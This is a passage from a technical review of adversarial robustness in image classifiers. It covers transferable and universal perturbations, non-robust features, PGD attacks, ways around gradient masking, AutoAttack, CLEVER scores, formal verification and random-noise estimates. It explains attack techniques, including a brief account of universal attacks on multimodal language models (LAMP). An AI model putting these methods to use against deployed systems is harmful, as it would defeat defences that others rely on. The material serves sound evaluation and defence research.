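| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 73.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 45.5 | 50.5 |

Each change made for one network altered at least 39% of labels on every other network. Transfer was strongest between similar architectures, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, so part of the weakness depends on the network's design. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that a change made for one image of a digit could fool several networks on that image, whereas each change here carries over to new images as well as new networks.

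Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the geometry of robustness, explain transfer between networks by the alignment of the normals to their decision boundaries. The curvature measurements fit this explanation. LeNet's subspace of positive curvature overlapped with that of another CIFAR-10 architecture much more than two random subspaces would. On ImageNet, VGG-16's boundary was also positively curved along a direction taken from CaffeNet's subspace in most of the cases shown.

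### Patterns that belong to the data

If different networks share weak directions, the cause may be the data they all train on. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well across the dataset but that a tiny change can reverse. Suppose there are two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and a feature assigns a number f(x) to each image x. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if that average becomes negative when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image.

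Such a feature can make many images vulnerable at once. In Ding and colleagues' example, average brightness determines the label, so making every pixel slightly brighter changes the label of nearly all the darker images.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images with labels that look wrong. They might take a picture of a dog, alter it slightly until an existing network labels it "cat", and store it as a training example of a cat. Crawford and colleagues explain that in one version of the dataset, only the non-robust features predict the new label. In another, the visible features also predict it, but misleadingly. If every dog is relabeled "cat", a new network could learn to call anything that looks like a dog a cat.

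*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that networks trained on such images still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images well. The small changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the new class. This would explain transfer, because any network that learns those patterns will respond to them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* disputes that these patterns should be called real features, and extends the question to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without labels. If the patterns are useful only to networks trained with labels, they may reflect that kind of training more than the images themselves. This difference matters little for the explanatory claim, because the training method would still be a cause that many inputs have in common.

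Universal changes behave like features. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which new label GoogLeNet most often gave each class, a few labels accounted for most of the classes, although the method had not targeted any label. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes changes made to produce a chosen label, such as "sea lion", in which a person can make out something like a sea lion. A correlation analysis showed that a universal change influences the prediction more than the image does, so the image acts almost like noise added to the change. This was not true of changes made for a single image.

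Attackers can build universal changes without the original training data. Zhang and colleagues list a method that used pictures from a different dataset and fooled VGG-16 on 92.2% of ImageNet validation images. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) describes a more recent method that uses no training images, yet its changes transfer better to most convolutional networks than those of methods that use them. The networks' weights contain enough of what was learned from the data for an attacker to work from.

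The features account does not explain every adversarial example. The adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found in single networks neither add nor remove a feature of the data.

### Longer changes and missed images

A defender of the explanatory claim can reply that universal changes are much larger than needed to fool a network on a single image. The one that fooled CaffeNet was about 40 times as long as the shortest harmful change at a typical image. Its root-mean-square size per pixel was about 5 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about an eighth of a level for the shortest change. Existing universal changes therefore do not explain why a typical image has an error so close by.

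This reply is strongest when ε is very small. At the 10/255 limit used for ImageNet, a single change fools the network on most images. At one-fortieth of that, an attacker would probably have to treat each image separately. In Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, quirks of one network were likewise common at 1/255 and almost absent at 8/255. How far vulnerability is shared therefore depends on ε, so a claim that it is local or shared needs to specify ε.

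The other reply is that universal changes miss some images, which might have only weaknesses of their own. Most of the images that the original 2016 method missed were vulnerable to some other universal change. Its change for VGG-16 left 21.7% of labels the same, but the method did not search for the best possible change. A later method in the survey by Zhang and colleagues fooled VGG-16 on 97.4% of images and GoogLeNet on 90.5%, with the same kind of limit on each pixel. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports a further gain of more than two percentage points on GoogLeNet.

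A network also has many universal changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training images, and these were almost perpendicular to one another, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. A two-label linear classifier, by contrast, has only one weak direction.

This variety makes the weakness hard to repair, because after training against a few directions, others in the subspace can still be used to fool the network. The researchers computed ten universal changes for VGG-F and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the data), adding one of the ten to each training image half of the time. A newly computed universal change then fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round the figure was 80.0%, and more rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

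Later defences recompute the universal change during training. Zhang and colleagues report that one such method takes 20 times as much computation as normal training, while a faster one updates the network and the change together. A third method trains against a separate change for each class, which improves robustness by a large margin.

### What makes a network's weaknesses line up

A network can be vulnerable at most inputs even when no single small change fools many of them. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary vulnerability at individual inputs separately from vulnerability to a single shared change. They studied compressible networks, in which a few neurons or directions carry most of the total weight, so engineers can delete the rest with little loss of accuracy.

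Concentrating a layer's weight in a few directions makes the layer more sensitive to changes along them. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the layer's total weight. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which measure how much the layer stretches its inputs along different directions. A layer with 100 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10 and never stretches a change to its input. A layer with only four nonzero singular values, each equal to 5, has the same norm but can stretch a change fivefold. The layer's weights determine these directions, so an attacker can use them on many inputs.

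In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, Barsbey and colleagues made a fully connected network more compressible while holding its Frobenius norm constant. In another, they raised the norm without encouraging compressibility. Both changes reduced robustness to ordinary attacks, but only compressibility made the network more vulnerable to universal attacks. They saw the same difference in ResNet18, a convolutional network.

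This is some of the clearest evidence about causes, because the researchers changed the network and watched the shared weakness appear.

Compressibility also reduced ordinary robustness in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and in adversarially trained networks. The evidence for a separate effect on universal changes comes from the fully connected network and ResNet18.

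### Newer architectures and adversarial training

The early experiments all used convolutional networks. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that universal changes designed for those networks have limits against vision transformers. Changes designed with newer models in mind do better. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) presents a single change that disrupts several large models for analysing tissue images, including models its designers could not inspect. Random noise of the same magnitude had a negligible effect.

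*LAMP* (2026) attacks language models that answer questions about several images at once. Its universal changes succeeded about 70% of the time against each of two defences, compared with 56% and 20% for an earlier attack. Universal weaknesses therefore also exist outside convolutional networks, although a change made for one architecture may work poorly on another.

A weaker kind of sharing is possible, in which each image needs its own change but attackers can search for all the changes in the same small space. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. Its proof that adversarial changes are "low-rank" applies to each input separately, since the subspace depends on the input. Its attack experiments are more relevant here because they use a search space learned from one network to attack others.

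They computed gradients for a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on up to 9,000 images. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and reconstructs it, to represent those gradients. To attack another network, they modified an existing attack, HopSkipJump, to search among the changes that the decoder could produce. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels, so it has to find a useful direction by trial and error.

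One target was a network trained from scratch to identify bird species. The unmodified attack found changes with a median ℓ2 length of 1.81. The median fell to about 0.6 with a search space learned from ImageNet pictures, about 0.76 with one learned from photographs of faces, and about 0.8 with one learned from cars. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks trained on natural images learn similar low-level features whatever the images show. Some of the improvement could also come from the decoder's architecture, which may favour smooth patterns whatever data it trains on. A comparison with an untrained decoder would help separate the two explanations.

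The learned space also made the attack more effective against adversarially trained networks. One ImageNet network kept the correct label on 76% of the test images under the unmodified attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, but on only 57% to 60% when the attack used the learned space. For a bird classifier with a different form of adversarial training, the median length of the attack's changes fell from 2.95 to about 0.9. Adversarial training thus leaves networks vulnerable along some directions that an attacker can learn from an ordinary network. The attack still searched separately at each image, so the experiment does not show that one fixed change would fool these networks on most images.

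When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, which finds the best flat subspace for the gradients, the attack did about as well as the unmodified version. In the 2016 result, by contrast, a flat subspace of only 100 dimensions raised the fooling rate from 10% to 38%. The 2016 subspace came from the network under attack, while the PCA subspace came from a different network. The directions common to many images in one network may form a nearly flat subspace, but the structure common to different networks may be harder to describe.

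## Finding or bounding the worst point in a neighbourhood

HopSkipJump found much shorter changes when it used a learned search space, even though the target network stayed the same. The length of the change an attack finds therefore depends on the quality of the attack as well as on the network.

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at x, since anyone can run the network on the altered image and check the label. A failed attack does not prove that the network is robust there. The size of the change an attack finds gives an upper limit on r(x), whereas a security guarantee needs a lower limit, as Goodfellow pointed out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner similarly note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that an attacker needs only one way through a defence, while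 a defender has to show that there is none.

Checking every point in the neighbourhood is infeasible because, even if pixels can take only 256 values, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3,072 neighbours at ε = 8/255, a number with about 3,780 digits. Random sampling helps little, because adversarial examples can fill a vanishingly small share of the neighbourhood. For a worst-case verdict, an evaluator has to search for the worst point or prove a limit on how bad it can be.

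### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. It tries to raise the network's loss, a number that grows as the correct label's score falls behind the others. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))).

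The attack starts at x or at a random point in the neighbourhood. It calculates the gradient of the loss L at the current point and moves every pixel by a small amount α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attack then repeats these steps from the new point.

The two-input network from the discussion of slope shows why the new gradient matters. Its output is max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), and an input has label 1 when the output is above 1. At (0.7, 0.65), the output is 1.4. Let ε be 0.22 under the ℓ∞ norm. The gradient of the output is (2, 0), so an attack that takes a single full-size step lowers x₁ by 0.22 and leaves x₂ unchanged. The output at the resulting point, (0.48, 0.65), is 1.13, so the label is still 1 and the attack fails.

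PGD with steps of 0.1 first moves to (0.6, 0.65), where the output is 1.25 and the gradient is (1, 1). The next step therefore lowers both values, reaching (0.5, 0.55) with an output of 1.05. Another step leads to (0.4, 0.45), but x₁ may not fall below 0.48, so the projection moves the point to (0.48, 0.45). The output there is 0.96, and the label has changed. The true ℓ∞ distance from (0.7, 0.65) to the boundary is 0.2. A tester using only the one-step attack would estimate it as 0.35, because the gradient at the original point is zero in the x₂ direction.

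PGD can still stop at a point that is worse than its surroundings but not the worst in the neighbourhood. To see how often this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses around each image were very similar, with no outliers. The end points were far apart, and the changes that led to them were almost perpendicular to one another. Each neighbourhood therefore seems to contain many separate points that are about equally bad.

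Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse points than PGD does, but they acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist. Their experiment is therefore evidence against much worse points only if gradients would lead an attack to them.

They also found harmful changes whose inner product with the gradient at x is negative. Moving from x straight towards such an adversarial example lowers the loss at first, so a test based on the gradient at x would have ruled that direction out. Margin and slope at x can predict the distance to the nearest error well but still be a poor guide to the other errors in the neighbourhood.

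### When gradients mislead the search

Gradient masking is a more serious problem. Suppose a designer rounds every pixel to one of eight levels before passing the image to an ordinary network. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD stays where it started. But a pixel that crosses a rounding threshold still jumps to the next level, and the network behind the rounding step is as sensitive as before, so the adversarial examples remain even though PGD can't find them.

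Athalye and colleagues describe three ways defences make gradients unreliable. Rounding and similar operations "shatter" the gradient, leaving it missing or wrong. Random alterations to the input or network make the gradient differ from one calculation to the next. Defences that run a network many times in a loop can make the gradient vanish or grow too large to use.

They found a way around each. For rounding, an attacker runs the real network forwards but calculates the gradient as if the rounding step left the image unchanged. This works because the rounded image is close to the original, so the approximate gradient still points in a useful direction. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For loops, the attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

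They tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. Under the new attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last. These figures leave out the adversarial training that some of the defences also included. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on misleading gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

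Masking can also happen by accident. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on probabilities that the network calculates from its scores. Suppose the correct label has a score of 3 and its only rival has a score of 1. The rival's probability is about 12%. If we multiply all the scores by 100, every input keeps its label, but the rival's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working in 32-bit precision rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss then becomes zero too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided its scores by a constant. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, found that accuracy under PGD was also unreliable for networks trained with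 defensive distillation, an early defence that tends to push these probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Evaluators can look for symptoms of masking. With full access to a network, a multi-step attack should do better than a single-step one, and an attack that uses gradients should do better than one that sees only outputs. If ε is large enough, every attack should succeed, since the attacker can replace the image with a different one. Athalye and colleagues treat any departure from these patterns as a warning. They also treat it as a warning if 100,000 or more random draws find an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed. They caution that the list may not catch every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating masking as a matter of degree.

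Gradient masking shows that evidence from gradients differs from evidence of robustness, though both can seem local. Gradients at x, or even at thousands of points around it, describe the network only very close to those points. Robustness at x depends on every point in the neighbourhood, and a network can be flat at almost all of them and still fail at some.

### An ensemble of attacks

Designing an attack for one defence takes time and skill, and the result depends on who designs it. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to give evaluators a standard test with no settings to choose. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail.

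Two of the four are versions of APGD, a modified PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole neighbourhood. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so it avoids the rounding problem.

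The third attack, FAB, looks for the shortest change that alters the label, whereas APGD looks for the highest loss within ε. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that four networks still labelled correctly at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255. The last column gives the figure each network's designers had reported.

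| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Defence A | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Defence B | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Defence C | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |

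The attacks give very similar results on the adversarially trained network in the first row. On the others, a tester who used the wrong attack would have badly overestimated robustness. Defence A looks very robust under one attack but has no robustness under another that differs mainly in its loss. On Defence B, FAB did not change any correct labels, while Square Attack did better than every gradient-based attack, which is a warning sign of masking. The four attacks together also did better on Defence B than any of them alone, because they succeeded on different images. Defence C is the network whose scores were too large.

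AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the other network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts, which takes much more computation. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that surviving it proves a network is robust.

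### Smooth attack paths and robust accuracy

If a failed attack is weak evidence, an evaluator might learn more from how it fails. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, compared three versions of a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, by recording every step of PGD attacks on them. One version had standard training, and the other two had adversarial training at different values of ε. The table gives their accuracy in percent under 20-step PGD with three random starts.

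| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

For 3,000 correctly labelled images per network, Durgule followed the attack from one random start and recorded the loss at each step, how closely each gradient's direction matched the previous one's, and the step at which the label first changed. The loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were nearly the same, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by almost 60 points. Durgule concludes that the shape of the loss curve does not reliably show how robust a network is.

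That comparison is flawed because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks have almost the same robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so we would expect similar curves. The large difference appears only in a neighbourhood twice as wide, for which the study recorded attacks but does not present the loss curves. The result does support the narrower conclusion that regular behaviour within one radius does not predict behaviour at a larger one. Yu and colleagues saw something similar when they plotted an adversarially trained MNIST network's scores around an image. The correct label's lead was nearly constant out to a distance of about 0.3, the ε used in training, and fell only beyond it.

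The gradient measurements are better evidence because they don't depend on comparing different radii. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the first step, successive gradients had an average similarity of 0.758 in the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 in the one trained at ε = 0.2. Yet the second network was slightly more robust at the same radius. Smooth, consistent gradients are therefore neither necessary for robustness nor a sign of it, at least in this small network.

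Durgule found that the step of first failure separated the networks best. But the share of images that survive all 20 steps is robust accuracy among correctly labelled images, measured from one random start. The measure therefore partly repeats the result it is supposed to predict. According to the study's accuracy figures, about 85% and 89% of correctly labelled images survive at ε = 0.1 in the two adversarially trained networks, so the measure is unlikely to separate those two clearly.

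### Estimating the steepest slope

The margin m(x) divided by the local Lipschitz constant L is a lower bound on r(x). Nobody can calculate L exactly for a large network, so in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating it by sampling. They called the resulting score CLEVER.

The method draws 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around x, calculates the length of the margin's gradient at each, and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times. The largest slope among half a million points is still probably less than the true maximum, so the method does not use it directly. Instead, it relies on a theorem about extremes, which states that if the largest value in a big random sample settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull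 family, because it has a finite upper end, as the slope must. They fit this distribution to the 500 batch maxima and take its upper end as the estimate L̂. The score is

CLEVER = min(m(x)/L̂, R).

With several labels, the method repeats the calculation for each rival label and takes the lowest score.

The score takes little enough computation to use on ImageNet networks, and it needs no attack. Weng and colleagues checked it against distances found by a strong attack. The score is not a valid lower limit on the change needed to fool the network if the attack succeeds with a smaller one. Under the ℓ2 norm, this happened for at most 4% of images with MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for 15% to 25% with Inception-v3, depending on the target label. They report that the score exceeded the attack's distance by a fairly small amount in those cases.

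They also tested whether the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the batch maxima, and it did for nearly every image. That test covers only the slopes the method sampled. If the steepest part of the neighbourhood fills a billionth of its volume, 512,000 random points will miss it 99.95% of the time, and the fit to the sampled slopes can still look excellent.

Goodfellow built a counterexample from this weakness. It rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before the input reaches a highly sensitive network. The rounding is invisible and hardly affects what the network can do, but it makes the slope exactly zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore scores the function as if it were constant and gives it the best possible score, although the network is as easy to fool as before. Strictly, CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a step function lacks, so Goodfellow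 replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, the sampled points will still almost certainly miss them.

The objection applies to more than staircase functions, because computers round every number and so no function they calculate is strictly continuous. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

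*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a reply published later that year, explains that the CLEVER score is a tool for designers who have full access to the network. These designers know about the rounding step and can use the technique from Athalye and colleagues to calculate gradients as if it were absent. CLEVER also works from the network's raw scores, which avoids vanishing probabilities, and its random sampling is likely to reach beyond any small region of masked gradients around x.

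They tested the technique on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images. Masking did not raise the average score for the most likely wrong label, which was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 when they reduced each colour to 3 bits, and 0.115 when they compressed the images as JPEGs.

The reply answers the staircase example only if the designer knows the staircase is there, and Goodfellow had already allowed that a user aware of the problem might get reasonable estimates. It does not help when gradient masking arises unnoticed, as it did in the network whose scores were too large for cross-entropy. CLEVER is useful for comparing networks or spotting a weak attack, but because the result is still an estimate, a high score cannot certify that a network is robust around an image.

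### Proving that no harmful change exists

A verifier replaces the estimate with a proof. It is sound if the network is robust at x whenever the verifier returns "robust". Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a sound verifier complete if it also never returns "unknown" and is right whenever it returns "not robust". To run faster, incomplete verifiers calculate bounds on the network's scores over the whole neighbourhood and return "unknown" if the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

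The two-input network shows why the bound can be loose. At (0.7, 0.65) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.18, x₁ is at least 0.52 and x₂ is at least 0.47, so x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.99. The other unit, max(0, x₁ − x₂), is at least 0. Adding these limits gives a lower bound of 0.99 on the output, which is too low to guarantee label 1. The output is actually at least 1.04 throughout the neighbourhood. The bound is lower because it adds each unit's minimum, and the two minimums occur at different points.

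Bound propagation avoids some of this loss by keeping each limit as a formula in the inputs. For any number a between 0 and 1, max(0, x₁ − x₂) is at least a(x₁ − x₂), so the output is at least

(1 + a)x₁ + (1 − a)x₂.

With a = 0, this gives 0.99 again. With a = 1, it gives 2x₁, which is at least 1.04, and the proof succeeds. In a deep network, each ReLU unit whose input might be positive or negative has its own a, and the verifier has to find good values for all of them. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that does this by gradient ascent, won the annual verification contest in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). A poor choice of a makes the limit weaker but still true, so a poor search, unlike a poor attack, cannot make a network seem robust when it isn't.

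A verifier can get a complete answer by splitting the problem into cases. The example network is linear when x₁ > x₂ and also when x₁ ≤ x₂, so the verifier calculates bounds for each case separately. If k units are undecided, there may be 2ᵏ cases, although good bounds usually settle many of them at once. Complete verifiers are therefore slow and often run out of time.

Together, attacks and proofs can bound robustness from above and below. In the example, the simplest bounds prove robustness for any ε below 0.175, the true distance is 0.2, and the one-step attack succeeds only once ε reaches 0.35. Croce and Hein report a real case in which the two bounds are close. AutoAttack left an MNIST network with 93.96% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and the network's designers had proved a lower bound of 93.32%, so only about 64 of the 10,000 test digits remained in doubt.

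Even a proof may not hold for points very close to the decision boundary. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs in finite precision, so such a point may have one label in theory and another on a particular machine. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one verifier could then prove a property while another disproved it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the altered input to lie strictly within the neighbourhood and specify which software checks the output. The organisers accept that this makes borderline results reproducible but does not settle which answer is right.

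### How large a network, and how robust

In 2018, Weng and colleagues noted that an exact answer for one input could take hours in a network with a few hundred neurons. The 2026 contest set problems on CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters (adjustable weights). A secondary track included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and its problems allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty, since one set of problems used networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

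Designers still have to simplify a network considerably before a verifier can handle it, as the contest's vision transformers show. Ladner and colleagues describe two models for CIFAR-10 with two and three layers, far fewer than usual, and accuracies of only about 60% and 62% on unaltered images. The permitted change was 1/255, one-eighth of the usual radius for attacks on CIFAR-10, and verifiers had 100 seconds per image. The designers had removed images that a simple verifier could already prove robust and images for which PGD with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example, so the remaining images were harder than average. After this selection, a faulty verifier that declared every image robust would seldom be shown to be wrong. Randomised smoothing can certify larger networks, but the guarantee applies to a noise-averaged version of the classifier.

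Attacks remain the main evidence of robustness for the most accurate networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 model, a wide residual network called MeanSparse, correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The highest figure under attack in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests was 59.53%. The 98 models in MeanSparse's category average 53.44%. Averages are lower on harder datasets, at 32.12% on CIFAR-100 with the same radius and 46.69% on ImageNet with a radius of 4/255.

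AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for about a fifth of the images that MeanSparse labels correctly. Those failures are certain, because each example can be checked. AutoAttack's four attacks found none for the rest, but a better search could still find some and lower the measured robust accuracy of 75.28%.

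## Estimating by random sampling how much of a neighbourhood fails

An attack searches for a single failure near an input, while random sampling estimates the failure share, p(x), which is the fraction of the neighbourhood that fails. Sampling needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. But it is unlikely to find rare failures, and for an image with thousands of pixels, failures can be extremely rare even when the decision boundary is very close to the input.

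### What a clean run of samples shows

Suppose that an evaluator draws n points at random from the neighbourhood of x and the network labels every one correctly. If the failure share is p, a clean run like this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can reject any p that would make the run less than 5% likely, which leaves

p(x) ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of a thousand draws fails, the upper bound on p(x) is about 0.3%. If none of a million fails, it is about three in a million. The bound holds for any network and any number of pixels, but it never reaches zero, so no number of draws can prove that the network is robust at x.

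The 95% confidence level applies to each image separately. If p(x) were exactly 3/n at each of 10,000 test images, about 500 of them would have no failures among their n samples.

### A close boundary that samples miss

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. In this example, a flat decision boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from the image, and we add random changes of length 0.5, five times the adversarial distance. A change crosses the boundary only if it moves the image at least 0.1 along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

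An attacker who knows the normal can cross the boundary with one step of length 0.1. A random change of length 0.5 has 3,072 components whose squares add up to 0.25. Since the change favours no direction, the square of its component along the normal averages 0.25/3,072. That component's typical size is therefore 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009, and it has to be 11 times larger to cross the boundary. The share of random changes that cross is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. At a billion draws per second, an evaluator would expect to wait more than a trillion years for the first failure.

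A random change of length δ in d dimensions generally moves the image about δ/√d along any fixed direction, so it typically has to be about √d times as long as the shortest harmful change to cause a failure. For this image, that length is about 5.5. The failure share rises steeply as δ approaches it, from about one in 70 million at a length of 1 to 0.3% at 2 and 13% at 5.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial changes with random ones. They trained a separate convolutional network on each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. From every correctly labelled image, they moved along the gradient of the loss, up to an ℓ2 length of 5, and recorded the shortest length that changed the label. This attack worked on between 70% and almost 100% of the test images, depending on the pair. On each image vulnerable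 to the attack, they then tried 2,000 random changes, scaled to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful attack. When the random changes were the same length as the attack, at least one of them changed the label on at most 0.26% of the vulnerable test images for any pair.

The journal version, by Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), adds more datasets. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable test images on which at least one random change worked. The figures for the first three datasets are medians over several two-class tasks.

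| Dataset | Values per image | 2 times the attack's length | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17 | 2.57 | 40.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.09 | 13.35 | 57.43 |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.07 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | – | – | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | – | – | 1.4 |

Even these percentages overstate how often random changes work, because an image counted if just one of its 2,000 noisy copies fooled the network. A picture of an aeroplane counted when the noise was 10 times as long as the attack, although only four of its copies fooled the network. The noise also pushed many pixels outside the valid range, and the researchers did not clip them before classification.

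Sutton and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem about a flat boundary at distance r from a single input. If an evaluator draws points uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the input, where δ is at least r, the share that crosses the boundary is at most

½ (1 − r²/δ²)^(d/2),

which shrinks exponentially as d grows. For the example above, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

The theorem explains why random changes are so bad at causing failures, but real boundaries don't follow the flat model closely. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 random draws in 3,072 dimensions, at 10 times the true adversarial distance, would include a failure for about one image in 36,000. The networks failed on about two images in five. Part of the difference may come from the attack, which followed a single straight line and could easily have missed a nearer boundary point. If the true distance were 60% of the attack's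 length, the flat model would predict failures on more than half of the images.

On Fashion-MNIST, the flat-boundary model instead overestimates failures. The images have only 784 pixels, so a flat boundary would produce a failure for about 99% of them at 10 times the distance, but the observed figure was 57%. A weak attack cannot explain this, because the model would predict even more failures if the true distance were shorter. The boundary must bend away from many of these images, or the wrong label must fill less space than the model assumes.

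Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the gap between random and chosen changes disappears. If the typical distance to the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the probability that a random change of fixed length crosses the boundary does not fall as d grows. The random networks in Bartlett and colleagues' theorems are like this, since their boundary is only about ||x||/√d from a typical input x. Random noise about as long as x would often cross it.

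### From an error rate to a distance

For a flat boundary under Gaussian noise, Han and colleagues' formula links the failure share to r(x)/σ, whatever the number of pixels. An evaluator can also use it in reverse, to estimate r(x) from noise. If a share μ of the noisy copies fails, with μ below one half, then

r(x) = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. In CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, so errors that look rare and remote imply another one 24 times closer.

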